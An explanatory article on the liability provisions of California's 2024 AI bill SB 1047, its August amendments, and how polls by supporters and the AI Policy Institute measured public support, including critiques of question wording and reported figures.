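# Polls on developer liability for catastrophic AI harms in the debate over California's SB 1047

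## What SB 1047 would have made developers liable for

SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, was a 2024 California bill that would have required the companies building the largest AI models to guard against catastrophes, and would have let the state sue those that failed to. Both houses of the legislature passed it in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. While it was pending, supporters and opponents both commissioned polls on it, with very different results. Whether those polls measured support for the bill's kind of liability (a legal duty to pay or otherwise answer for harm) depends on what the bill would have done, and that changed about six weeks before the veto.

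State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote the bill. Its sponsors, which in California are outside groups that put a bill forward and campaign for it, were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024). The California Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress opposed it. In June 2024, a favorable analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) described the bill's targets as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

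### Covered models and their developers' duties

The bill applied only to "covered models". A new model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing at average cloud prices. A startup that trained its own model for $20 million was therefore outside the bill, regardless of what the model did. A company that fine-tuned a covered model, meaning it trained the model further, became the developer of a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency could change the operation thresholds but not the dollar amounts, which rose only with inflation.

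SB 1047 would have required developers, before training a model, to protect it against theft and tampering, build in a way to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol would have explained how the developer would test for dangerous abilities and when it would order a shutdown. Developers would have had to publish the protocol with sensitive parts redacted and give the Attorney General the full version on request.

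Before releasing a model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a catastrophe, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care over safeguards. It could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk remained. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. A senior executive would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance, and the company would have had 72 hours to report any safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that determine its outputs). Other provisions would have protected whistleblowers and required operators of large computing clusters to identify their biggest customers.

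### Critical harm

The bill's term for the catastrophes in question was "critical harm". The final text listed four kinds:

- The creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties.
- Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, where a model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it.
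- Conduct by a model, acting with limited human oversight, that causes mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage and that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it.
- Other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

A developer could have been liable for what a terrorist or hacker did with its model, because the bill required only that the model "materially enabled" the harm. The bill set no minimum number for "mass casualties". It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm from a combination of programs to which the model had not materially contributed. Everyday harms that AI already causes, such as scams, deepfakes and unfair decisions about loans or jobs, fell outside the definition unless they reached the scale of the listed catastrophes.

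### Fault, plaintiffs and payments

A company can be liable for harm under negligence or strict liability. Under negligence, the ordinary rule, it has to pay only if it was careless. California already had such a rule in section 1714(a) of its Civil Code, which makes people responsible for injuries that result from their "want of ordinary care or skill". The Senate Judiciary Committee set out that section as existing law. A plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to meet it and thereby caused a loss. Under strict liability, a company can have to pay even if it was careful. A company that blasts rock with dynamite, for example, usually has to pay for a neighbor's cracked walls, because blasting is dangerous however well it is done.

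SB 1047 followed the negligence model. The developer's central duty was to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could weigh the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with the protocols of companies with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks, but no single factor was decisive. A few duties, such as hiring an auditor and meeting the 72-hour deadline, applied no matter how careful the developer was otherwise. A developer that had met all its duties would not have been liable under the bill even after a catastrophe, whereas strict liability would have made it liable for the harm.

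Under SB 1047, only the Attorney General could have sued a developer for penalties or damages, although an employee who suffered retaliation for speaking up could have asked a court for an order to stop it. The bill would have given victims no new claim of their own, but it would have left other laws and remedies in place. People hurt in a disaster could still have sued under section 1714(a), as they can today.

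SB 1047 allowed both damages, which compensate for a loss and rise with its size, and civil penalties, which punish a violation, go to the state and follow a formula in the statute. A developer's penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 percent for any later one. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the penalties would be up to $10 million and $30 million, far less than the $500 million in damage that made a cyberattack a critical harm.

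The bill set no cap on damages, and a court could have added punitive damages, which California reserves for malice, oppression or fraud. The final text did not specify who would receive the damages, although committee summaries of earlier drafts mention "persons aggrieved". The bill would have voided contract terms that shifted the liability to customers. If a group of affiliated companies had unreasonably structured itself to avoid paying, a court could have held all of them responsible.

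SB 1047 would have required developers to guard against the risk of "critical harm", but less serious harm could have led to a penalty. A violation only had to cause death, injury, property damage or theft, or pose an imminent threat to public safety. A careless developer could therefore have paid a penalty over a modest accident, and even a disaster would not have led to a penalty if the developer had been careful. The bill is usually described as imposing "liability for catastrophic harm", but it came closer to imposing liability for neglecting precautions against catastrophe when that neglect caused harm or imminently threatened public safety.

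### The August 2024 amendments

The condition that someone be hurt or in imminent danger was added late. Wiener agreed to amendments on August 15, 2024, in response to advice from the AI industry. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024), a list of the bill's versions on a site that tracks legislation, dates the rewritten texts August 19 and August 22. The draft they replaced, the July 3 version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), was tougher on developers in several respects.

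Under the July draft, the Attorney General could seek the full 10 or 30 percent penalty for any violation from January 1, 2026 onward, even if no one had been harmed. This power to penalize a developer for poor safety practice before harm occurs is called pre-harm enforcement. The argument for it is that a fine after mass casualties comes too late to save anyone, and that the damages from a large enough disaster may be more than the company can pay. The argument against it is that a court would be punishing a company over a danger that nobody has yet observed. The final text tied the developer's penalty to actual harm or an imminent threat.

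The amendments made injunctions, which are court orders to do something or stop doing it, available in more cases. Under the July version, a court could order a developer to modify, shut down or delete a model only if the model had already caused harm or posed an imminent risk. The final text dropped that condition and allowed "injunctive or declaratory relief" for a violation. The Attorney General therefore lost the power to fine a developer before there was harm or an imminent risk of it, but could still have sought an injunction. The final text also kept some penalties that didn't require harm, though not for developers' safety failures. For example, an operator of a computing cluster that did not check its customers faced up to $50,000 for a first violation.

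The standard of conduct also changed, from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care." The July draft required a developer's protocol to provide reasonable assurance that its models would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critics feared that no developer could meet this demand about results, even though the draft explicitly did not require full or practical certainty. Reasonable care concerned the developer's conduct instead. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) called it a well-established common-law standard, which means that judges already had a long line of negligence cases to draw on. It is hard to tell how far the two standards would have differed in court, since both depended on what was reasonable.

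The amendments also removed the Frontier Model Division, a new state office that would have reviewed developers' certifications, issued safety guidance, charged fees and advised the Attorney General on possible violations. They moved part of its work to the Government Operations Agency. They kept the Board of Frontier Models, which would have supervised the division, and expanded it from five members to nine. The July draft would have required executives to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, a crime. The final text required only an ordinary signed statement, and a false one could bring only civil penalties.

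Among the smaller changes, a harm that a model enabled counted only if the model had "materially" enabled it, and the bill covered fine-tuned models only above the $10 million threshold. Another change was stricter for developers, moving the start of yearly outside audits to 2026 from the July draft's 2028.

### A cyberattack on a power grid under both versions

Suppose a developer spends $200 million on the computing power to train a covered model. In late 2026, a criminal group gets precise instructions from the model for breaking into the control systems of a California electricity grid. The resulting blackout kills nobody but causes $600 million of damage.

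The blackout is a critical harm under either version of the bill because a power grid is critical infrastructure, the damage exceeds $500 million, and the model gave precise instructions. The developer could dispute this by showing that the same instructions were available elsewhere. The July draft required only that they be publicly accessible from another source. The final text required that an ordinary person could reasonably access them, so instructions found only on an obscure technical forum might not have been enough.

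A critical harm alone would not have made a developer liable, so the Attorney General would have had to prove a violation. If a company's protocol promised tests of the model's hacking abilities and managers skipped them to meet a launch date, that would have been strong evidence under the final text that the company had not taken reasonable care, especially if competitors ran such tests. Skipping the tests would also have plainly violated the requirement, in both versions, that developers carry out their protocols as written.

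The penalty for a first violation is at most $20 million in both the July draft and the final text, but the final text makes it harder to win because the violation must be one that "causes" the harm. In the July draft, skipping the tests was enough for the penalty, with or without a blackout. Under the final text, the developer's lawyers would argue that the criminals caused the blackout, or that the tests would not have revealed the problem, and the bill contained no rule to settle such arguments. The Attorney General could also seek damages, which might approach the full $600 million. The utility and its customers could bring their own negligence suits under existing law, but would face much the same argument about causation.

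A whistleblower might instead have revealed the skipped tests six months earlier, in the spring of 2026, before any attack. Under the July draft, the Attorney General could have sued at once for up to $20 million, but could not have had the model shut down without showing an imminent risk. Under the final text, the Attorney General could have asked a court to order the tests, but could have collected a penalty only by showing that the lapse was an imminent threat to public safety. The amendments therefore made much more difference to a careless developer that had caused no harm than to one whose carelessness had led to a disaster.

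### From SB 294 to the veto

- September 2023: Wiener puts forward SB 294, the Safety in Artificial Intelligence Act, an "intent bill" that announces plans for a later law.
- February 7, 2024: Wiener introduces SB 1047.
- May 21: The Senate passes the bill, 32–1.
- June 18: The Assembly's privacy committee holds its hearing.
- August 15: Wiener agrees to the amendments.
- August 28: The Assembly passes the amended bill, 48–16.
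- August 29: The Senate approves the Assembly's changes, 30–9.
- September 9: The bill reaches the governor.
- September 29: Newsom vetoes it.

Published totals for the final votes differ. The official record for the Assembly, the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024), lists 48 ayes and 16 noes by name. People polled before mid-August were giving an opinion on a bill that included penalties for developers even before any harm occurred. The bill no longer included those penalties by September.

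### Survey terms

A poll's margin of error shows how far a result is usually off through sampling chance alone. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, a result near 50 percent has a margin of about 3 percentage points either way for a random sample of 1,000 people, and about 10 points for 100 people. The margin does not cover slanted wording or a sample that differs systematically from the public, both of which can move a result much further than chance does. Political pollsters often report on likely voters, who are identified by their voting history or their own answers and whose views may differ from those of all adults. The toplines are a poll's overall results and question wording. The crosstabs break the results down by party, age or other groups, each with a larger margin of error than the whole sample because it contains fewer people. A push question's wording moves respondents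 toward a particular answer, for instance by giving only one side's arguments. Critics often call a survey with such questions a "push poll", although pollsters strictly use that name for mass calls that spread a political message under the guise of a survey. Campaigns also use one-sided questions openly to find out which arguments work, but the answers are poor evidence of what the public thought before hearing those arguments.

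## The bill sponsors' polls of May and September 2024

In two polls paid for by groups behind SB 1047, 77 percent of likely California voters backed the proposal in May 2024, and 78 percent of registered voters nationwide backed it in September. Both polls described the bill in nearly the same way, so their similar results are little evidence of how people would have responded to a different description.

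### The May poll of California voters

David Binder Research, a polling firm, interviewed 800 likely California voters on May 18–22, 2024. The state Senate passed the bill during the polling, on May 21. The firm's summary memo, *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), lists no client, but The American Prospect, a political magazine, reported in August that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund had commissioned the poll. The fund is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety and was one of the bill's three sponsors.

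Seventy-seven percent of respondents supported the proposal, and 55 percent chose "strongly support". The memo gives no figure for opposition, so the other 23 percent could have been mostly opponents or mostly undecided. Support rose to 82 percent after respondents received information about the bill's "core provisions". The same people answered both times, so the rise probably isn't just sampling chance. The memo doesn't include the information they received, which could have been a neutral summary or a list of the bill's most popular features.

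The poll also asked about AI companies and regulation in general. Sixty-six percent of voters did not trust the companies to focus adequately on safety, while 25 percent did. Eighty-six percent called AI safety regulations an important priority for California, including 61 percent who called them very important. The memo's opening paragraph describes this result more strongly, with a "vast majority" of voters calling state action a very high priority.

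### The description of the bill

Respondents to both polls were told that California companies developing the "next generation of most powerful AI systems" would have to test them for safety risks before release. If the tests showed that a system could be used to cause "catastrophic harm to society", the company would have to add "reasonable safeguards". The examples of catastrophic harm were disrupting the financial system, shutting down the power grid and creating biological weapons. A company that failed to test or add safeguards "could be held accountable by the Attorney General of California".

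This is a fairly accurate short account of the bill's main duties. The bill's definition of critical harm clearly covered biological weapons and power grids, and plausibly the financial system too, because critical infrastructure included systems vital to economic security. The description is slightly too narrow, because the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based.

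The choice of details favored the bill, though. The published wording described vivid disasters and "reasonable" precautions, but included no opposing arguments and nothing about what compliance would cost. It also left out the outside audits, the shutdown capability and the ban on releasing a model that still posed an unreasonable risk, any of which could have seemed heavy-handed to some voters or reassuring to others.

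Some of the omissions mattered more in May than in September. The June 5 version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) shows what the bill looked like during the May poll. The bill then covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations or if developers could expect it to perform about as well as a model of that size. The June changes added the $100 million cost threshold. The May text also called for tests that could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a dangerous capability, a more demanding standard than the words "reasonable safeguards" suggest. Lawmakers had softened both provisions by September, but the description given to voters stayed the same.

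### What "held accountable" could mean

Neither poll used the word "liable" in its description of the proposal. "Held accountable" could mean a fine, a lawsuit for damages, a court order or a criminal charge, and respondents had to decide for themselves which it meant. People who wanted companies to pay for disasters could support the proposal, as could people who wanted safety tests but disliked lawsuits.

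The phrase "held accountable" also covered different powers in the May and September polls, because the August amendments removed most of the penalties that developers could face before any harm occurred. The supporters' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* notes that courts could still order a developer to modify or stop its behavior. The phrase was therefore still accurate in September, but a developer that had only failed to test would usually have faced a court order instead of a fine.

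The phrase arguably fitted the bill better than "liability for catastrophic harm" would have. The bill required developers to take precautions, and only the Attorney General could have sued for penalties or damages under it. Most people presumably know that an attorney general enforces the law, so respondents who objected to any legal consequences had a reason to say no. The results are some evidence that voters accepted state enforcement of safety duties, but much weaker evidence on liability itself, because respondents judged testing, safeguards and enforcement together. A pollster could have separated these by giving half the sample the description without its last sentence and comparing the answers. Neither poll's published results include such a comparison.

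### The September poll

YouGov, an online polling company, surveyed 1,136 registered voters across the United States on September 11–13, when the bill was already on Newsom's desk. The client was Economic Security Project Action, whose California branch co-sponsored the bill. The poll was part of an omnibus survey, in which several clients can buy questions, and the full results are in Economic Security Project Action's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024).

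In September, YouGov put a new introduction before the May description, telling respondents that the California legislature had recently passed a bill to regulate AI and that the bill could have national effects because so many AI companies were based there. This made the question relevant to people outside California, but it may also have made the bill seem more established than a proposal. The description didn't include the bill's name or number in either poll.

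Overall, 78 percent supported the bill (54 percent strongly and 24 percent somewhat), 12 percent opposed it, and 10 percent were not sure. YouGov then asked whether Newsom should sign or reject the bill, this time without a "not sure" option. Eighty percent said he should sign it, and 20 percent said he should reject it.

The 80 percent for signing isn't comparable to the 78 percent on the first question, because everyone had to pick a side on signing, including the tenth of the sample that had just been unsure. The favorable share rose by 2 points from the first question to the second, while the unfavorable share rose by 8. Among the 90 percent who gave an opinion on the first question, about 87 percent were in favor (78 out of 90), so on that basis the 80 percent for signing is the less favorable result.

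The missing option may not fully explain the change. The signing question also named Newsom, a Democrat, which could have put off some Republicans. A voter can like a bill's aims but hesitate to make it law. The published figures show only the net change, so people may also have switched in both directions.

A third question mentioned the bill's plan for a publicly owned cloud computing center for companies and academic researchers. When YouGov asked respondents to consider both the safety testing and the center, support for signing fell to 72 percent, and strong support fell from 51 to 39 percent. The question somewhat overstated the provision. Under the final text in the California Legislature's records, a consortium would have developed a framework for the center, known as CalCompute, and only if the state budget provided money. Still, more detail didn't always help the bill, although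 it had in the May poll.

### Results by party

Majorities of both parties supported the bill in both polls. The table shows the percentage in favor on each question.

| Group | David Binder Research, May: support | YouGov, September: support | YouGov: sign | YouGov: sign, with computing center |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 77 | 78 | 80 | 72 |
| Democrats | 82 | 85 | 90 | 85 |
| Republicans | 73 | 71 | 71 | 59 |
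| Independents | 73 | 77 | 77 | 70 |

Republican support was the same on YouGov's first two questions, but Republican opposition rose from 17 to 29 percent when "not sure" was no longer an option. Including the computing center lowered support for the bill by 12 points among Republicans and 5 among Democrats. The figures for independents are imprecise because YouGov's weighted sample had only 49 of them, which puts the margin of error above 10 points.

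In the May poll, support after voters received the extra information was also similar across racial and ethnic groups, at 82 percent among white and African American voters, 83 percent among Latino voters and 87 percent among Asian American and Pacific Islander voters.

### How the sponsors presented the findings

The sponsors publicized the 80 percent figure. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), a press release of September 18, correctly states in its text that 80 percent of registered voters wanted Newsom to sign the bill, but its headline describes this as support for the bill. The release mentions neither the 78 percent nor the 72 percent. The group's shorter file of toplines also omits the computing center question, although the group published the result in the crosstabs.

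The campaign reported the number less precisely over time. The campaign page *Help spread the word!* attributed 80 percent support to "Americans", a larger group than registered voters. On the day of the veto, Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) described the bill as "supported by 80% of voters nationally".

Later statements also reported the May poll inexactly. The September press release put distrust of technology companies at "over two-thirds", slightly above the memo's 66 percent. *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), a joint statement by the bill's sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, listed "77% of California voters" among the members of the bill's coalition. Those voters had answered a question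 about an unnamed proposal, three months before the main amendments. The statement also quotes Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice giving the poll's three examples of catastrophe in the same words, so the poll's wording also served as a campaign message.

The September press release also cited a poll by the Latino Community Foundation (2024) as showing 75 percent support for SB 1047 among Latino voters in California. The foundation, which backed the bill too, surveyed 902 voters by phone and online. Its announcement of the poll doesn't include the SB 1047 result, but reports that eight in ten respondents would be more likely to vote for a candidate who supported regulating AI for safety.

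### How much the polls can show

The May poll's best feature is its sample. David Binder Research drew names from the voter file, which lists registered voters and their voting histories, and asked people whether they expected to vote in November. It contacted them by cell phone, landline, email and text message, and interviewed them in English and Spanish. This made the poll more likely to include people who rarely answer one kind of contact or who would have struggled with an English-only survey. The margin of error was 3.5 points, far too small to put majority support in doubt.

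YouGov drew its sample from the internet, which leaves more room for bias in who takes part. The company weighted the results by gender, age, race, education, region and 2020 presidential vote, and reported a margin of error of 3.1 points. A larger limitation is that the poll was national, and the published results have no separate figures for Californians, Newsom's constituents.

Good sampling can't make up for a one-sided question. The same firm's later *Delaware Voter Survey* (David Binder Research, 2025), about a corporate law bill, measured opinion after a brief description and again after arguments from supporters and opponents. If the firm tested opposing arguments on Californians in 2024, the memo doesn't report them. Many respondents had probably never heard of SB 1047, so the description may have been all they had to go on.

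The majorities are still large enough to be some evidence of support for the bill. In the YouGov poll, even if every unsure voter had opposed the bill, opponents would have had to win over more than a third of its supporters to reach a majority.

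## The AI Policy Institute's polls of July and August 2024

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) polled Californians on SB 1047 three times in the summer of 2024. Its description of the bill included the word "liability", unlike the one in the sponsors' polls. AIPI found 59 percent support for the bill in early July, 65 percent in early August and 70 percent in late August. The first two polls also asked separately about holding developers liable for catastrophic harms, which 70 percent supported in July and 80 percent in August.

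### AIPI's aims

AIPI is a think tank that Daniel Colson founded to advocate oversight of AI, with an emphasis on catastrophic risks. It openly uses polls for that purpose. In *New Poll*, its press release on the July survey, AIPI describes a need for an organization to "gauge and shape public opinion" and says it wants to "pressure lawmakers to take action". It also argues that politicians have an incentive to slow AI down because a strong majority of voters favor this.

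AIPI was not a sponsor of the bill, but in 2023 it ran a poll with Encode Justice, one of the sponsors, on SB 294, Wiener's earlier bill. It published the results in *Poll Finds Majority of Californians Back Safeguards on AI Usage*. The press releases on the July and early August polls name no outside client.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, helped to publicize the July poll. In the institute's *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024), its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, said the results confirmed "how little impact" the campaign against such measures had had. One poll can't show that, because measuring a campaign's effect requires at least one comparable result from before it.

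An advocacy group can still run a sound poll. The July survey is easier to check than the sponsors' May poll because AIPI published the full wording and the results for 16 groups.

### The description of the bill

AIPI's first question in July described a law that would require safety tests and create liability for developers if their models caused catastrophic harm "and they did not take appropriate precautions". AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), its toplines file, has the full text. Because of the condition about precautions, the question describes negligence, the kind of liability that SB 1047 used. This wording is closer to the bill on this point than the phrase in the sponsors' polls, "held accountable by the Attorney General".

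AIPI's description of the bill was milder than the early July draft. That draft would have let the Attorney General seek penalties even if nobody had been harmed, whereas AIPI mentioned liability only for catastrophic harm that had already happened. The description fit the bill better after the August amendments removed most penalties for developers before harm occurred, but it still left out the penalties for less serious harm and for imminent threats to public safety.

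AIPI then gave both sides' arguments. Supporters worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and thought California had to make sure developers took precautions as their models became more powerful. Opponents expected the bill to harm innovation, create needless red tape and drive companies out of the state, with small and open-source developers suffering most. They also accused supporters of "fear mongering".

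The opponents' case was slightly longer, at 55 words to the supporters' 47, but biological weapons are a more vivid prospect than red tape, and the accusation of fear mongering may have made opponents seem dismissive of a danger that respondents had just read about. A Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill told The American Prospect that AIPI's later version was "a much fairer question" than the one in a poll for the bill's opponents, but acknowledged that people could dispute the choice of arguments.

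Neither side's arguments dealt with liability. Respondents did not read that a developer might have to pay for a stranger's crime, or that victims could already sue careless companies under existing law. Nor did they read the main argument for liability, that the prospect of paying for a disaster gives a company a reason to prevent it. They also had to accept or reject the safety tests and the liability together. The 59 percent therefore supported a package that included liability, after reading a short debate about other issues.

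### The July results

AIPI surveyed 1,000 people in California on July 9 using web panels, which are pools of people who have signed up for online surveys. It weighted the answers by education, gender, race, 2020 election results and "survey engagement", which it does not define in the toplines. The survey was only in English, so it missed Californians who needed another language. AIPI calls the participants "respondents" in the toplines and "voters" in the press release.

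Fifty-nine percent supported the bill, 20 percent opposed it and 22 percent were not sure. (The figures total 101 because of rounding.) Support was 71 percent among Democrats, 51 percent among independents and 44 percent among Republicans, a third of whom opposed the bill. In the sponsors' May poll, 73 percent of Republicans had supported it. The two polls differed in their samples as well as their questions, so they can't show how much of that gap came from the opponents' arguments.

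Fifty-seven percent of respondents agreed more with the supporters' arguments, 16 percent agreed more with the opponents', and 27 percent were not sure. On a separate question, 57 percent wanted California to lead on regulating AI, while 16 percent wanted it to avoid harsh regulations.

The answer options also made a large difference to another result. Sixty percent thought SB 1047 was "just right," 25 percent thought it was not aggressive enough, and only 14 percent thought it was too aggressive. So 85 percent apparently thought the bill went far enough or should go further, though only 59 percent had supported it. The published results for this question have no "not sure" category, and "just right" is an easy choice for someone without a firm opinion.

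In July, supporters outnumbered opponents by almost three to one, and Colson called the results a "decisive public mandate for AI regulation". But more than a fifth of respondents did not choose a side, even after reading a description and arguments. When AIPI asked whether Newsom should sign the bill, 34 percent were unsure.

AIPI's press release emphasized that 64 percent of respondents who worked in the tech industry supported the bill. The finding was useful to the campaign because much of the opposition came from technology companies, but it is imprecise. Overall results were usually close to those of people outside the industry, which implies that tech workers were very roughly an eighth of the weighted sample. If weighting affected their results as much as everyone else's, their margin of error was about 15 points. The category also covered the whole tech industry, so most of these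 people probably did not build large AI models.

### Support for liability as a separate provision

After the main question, AIPI asked about eight provisions of the bill one at a time. These are the July results, in percent.

| Provision | Support | Oppose | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety measures against hazardous capabilities | 74 | 5 | 20 |
| Cybersecurity, testing, safety protocols and risk management | 73 | 9 | 18 |
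| Emergency shutdown capability | 73 | 6 | 20 |
| Liability for catastrophic harms | 70 | 9 | 20 |
| Tests for whether a model could cause catastrophic harm | 67 | 11 | 22 |
| Cloud companies tracking who builds AI models | 59 | 11 | 31 |
| A public cloud computing platform | 54 | 11 | 35 |
| A Frontier Model Division | 53 | 13 | 34 |

Liability was about as popular as the main safety requirements. The small differences near the top of the table mean little. For example, two items that both mentioned testing were 6 points apart.

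Liability had 11 points more support than the bill as a whole and less than half as much opposition. All eight provisions had less opposition than the bill, including those with less support, so the difference is more likely to come from how AIPI asked the questions than from a particular liking for the liability provision. AIPI gave the opponents' arguments alongside the question about the bill but did not repeat them with each provision. People can also like several parts of a bill and still think that together they require too much.

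AIPI's crosstabs show majority support for liability in every group the institute reported, including 80 percent of Democrats, 60 percent of independents and 63 percent of Republicans. Republicans supported liability much more than they supported the bill. Only 36 percent of them supported the Frontier Model Division, the proposed state office. Support for liability exceeded support for the office by 27 points among Republicans and 12 among Democrats. Republicans may have preferred courts to a new agency, but 66 percent of them also supported mandatory safety measures, so they were not rejecting regulation in general.

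The press release misreports some of these results. It puts support for liability among tech workers at 60 percent, but the figure in the crosstabs is 73 percent. The 60 percent figure is tech workers' support for the next provision, the tests for catastrophic harm. For those tests, the release gives the results for emergency shutdown, 73 percent overall and 70 percent among tech workers, instead of 67 and 60. The first error understates tech workers' support for liability, so it did not help AIPI's case on that point, but the crosstabs are the better source for the poll's numbers.

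The wording is a bigger problem than the misplaced figures. AIPI asked whether respondents supported this element of the bill: "Hold developers of large models liable for catastrophic harms caused by their models." The question no longer included the condition about precautions. Read literally, it describes strict liability, whereas SB 1047 followed the negligence model.

Suppose the developer in the earlier example of a $600 million blackout had run every test in its protocol, found nothing alarming and added sensible safeguards. Under the literal wording of AIPI's item, it would still have to pay if its model had caused the harm, but it would not have been liable under SB 1047. Someone who thought companies should answer only for carelessness would have had a reason to support the bill and oppose the item.

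Some respondents may have read the item more narrowly, assuming that the condition about precautions from the main question still applied, since AIPI introduced each provision as part of the same bill. Others may have taken "liable" to mean "responsible" in a general sense, without thinking about the difference between negligence and strict liability. The 70 percent probably includes people with all of these views. AIPI could have separated them by also asking about a developer that had taken every reasonable precaution.

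The phrase "caused by their models" is also ambiguous. In the blackout example, criminals attack the grid with a model's help. Some people would blame only the criminals, and might think a model "causes" harm only when it acts by itself. The bill covered both situations if the model had materially enabled the harm. AIPI's item may therefore have seemed narrower than the bill on this point, although it was broader on precautions.

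The results are reasonable evidence that most Californians liked the idea of holding developers liable for catastrophes. They don't show respondents' views on what a developer must have done wrong to be liable, who should be able to sue, or how much the developer should pay.

### Whether support grew during the summer

AIPI surveyed another 1,000 California voters online on August 4–5. According to AIPI's press release, *Poll*, 65 percent supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it. The table compares the published results with those from July. The August "not sure" figure is 100 percent minus support and opposition.

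| Result (percent) | July 9 | August 4–5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support the bill | 59 | 65 | +6 |
| Oppose the bill | 20 | 25 | +5 |
| Not sure about the bill | 22 | 10 | −12 |
| Agree more with supporters' arguments | 57 | 70 | +13 |
| Agree more with opponents' arguments | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Support liability for catastrophic harms | 70 | 80 | +10 |
| Support safety measures | 74 | 83 | +9 |
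| Support cybersecurity protections | 73 | 83 | +10 |
| Support emergency shutdown | 73 | 82 | +9 |

To judge whether the 6-point rise in support for the bill was real, it helps to know how precise the polls were. For a random sample of *n* people, the margin of error at the 95 percent confidence level is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where *p* is the share giving a particular answer. The margin is widest when *p* is one half, and for 1,000 people it is then 3.1 points. AIPI reported margins of 5.2 points in July and 4.9 in August.

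Weighting probably explains the wider margins. If a panel has too few people from some group, each of their answers is given more weight, and the result then depends heavily on a few people. Solving the margin-of-error formula for *n* gives the effective sample size, which is the size of a random sample that would be equally precise. It is (0.98/0.052)², or about 355 people, for July and 400 for August.

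For the sponsors' national poll, YouGov interviewed 1,136 people on behalf of Economic Security Project Action and reported a much smaller margin of error, 3.1 points, which implies an effective sample of about 1,000. Wide margins were not unusual for AIPI, which also reported 4.9 points for a separate survey of 1,053 people.

The margin of error for the difference between two separate polls is the square root of the sum of their squared margins, here √(5.2² + 4.9²), or about 7.1 points. The 6-point rise in support is smaller than that, so chance could have produced it even if nobody had changed their mind.

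Opposition also rose, by 5 points, so the bill's lead grew only from 39 points in July to 40 in August. Among people who took a side, support fell slightly, from 75 to 72 percent. The clearest change was in the share who were not sure, which fell from 22 to 10 percent, far more than the margin of error of about 5 points for results of that size.

Support for each of the four provisions rose by 9 or 10 points, compared with margins of error of about 6 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the increases. But they aren't four independent confirmations, because the same people answered all four questions. If a sample happens to include many people who like regulation, or who tend to agree with whatever a pollster proposes, all four results will be high.

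Californians' support for the bill may really have grown. It was in the news, and people who heard about it could have formed an opinion and then approved of its individual provisions too. The 13-point rise in agreement with supporters' arguments fits this explanation, since agreement with opponents' arguments did not increase.

A change in how AIPI ran the survey could have produced a similar pattern. Different panels attract different people, and a less prominent "not sure" option would push more respondents to choose a side. Support for the four provisions rose almost equally, even though they ranged from cybersecurity to liability. Such even increases are more likely if the August respondents were readier to give an opinion, or to say yes, than if they were reacting to news about particular parts of the bill.

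The results for the Frontier Model Division also give some reason for doubt. In AIPI's July poll, 53 percent supported creating the division and 13 percent opposed it. In August, AIPI asked whether the division should stay in the bill, and 56 percent wanted to keep it while 16 percent wanted to remove it. The questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but support was only slightly higher when respondents chose between keeping and removing the division.

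AIPI's late August poll found 70 percent support, with a reported margin of error of 4.2 points. The American Prospect, which called the poll "just-released" on August 28, quoted the start of the main question, which matches the July description word for word. The 5-point rise since early August is within the combined margin of about 6.5 points, but the 11-point rise since July is larger than the combined margin of about 6.7.

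Sampling chance is thus a poor explanation for the whole rise from July to late August, though it could explain either step. A change of panel or format between July and August could still account for much of it. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reported the institute's next poll of Californians, which found support of just over six in ten in mid-September, nearer to the July result than to the late August one. But that poll is hard to compare with the earlier ones, because AIPI wrote it with an opponent of the bill and used new questions. The three summer polls are good evidence of majority support for the bill as AIPI described it, but weak evidence that this support was growing.

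### Liability after harm or enforcement before it

The early August poll also asked about changes to the bill that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had requested. Sixty-nine percent thought the bill should, in the words of the press release, "enforce safety standards before any potential harm occurs". Seventeen percent agreed with what AIPI called Anthropic's framework, under which the bill would "only hold companies liable after catastrophic harm occurs". The remaining 14 percent presumably chose neither.

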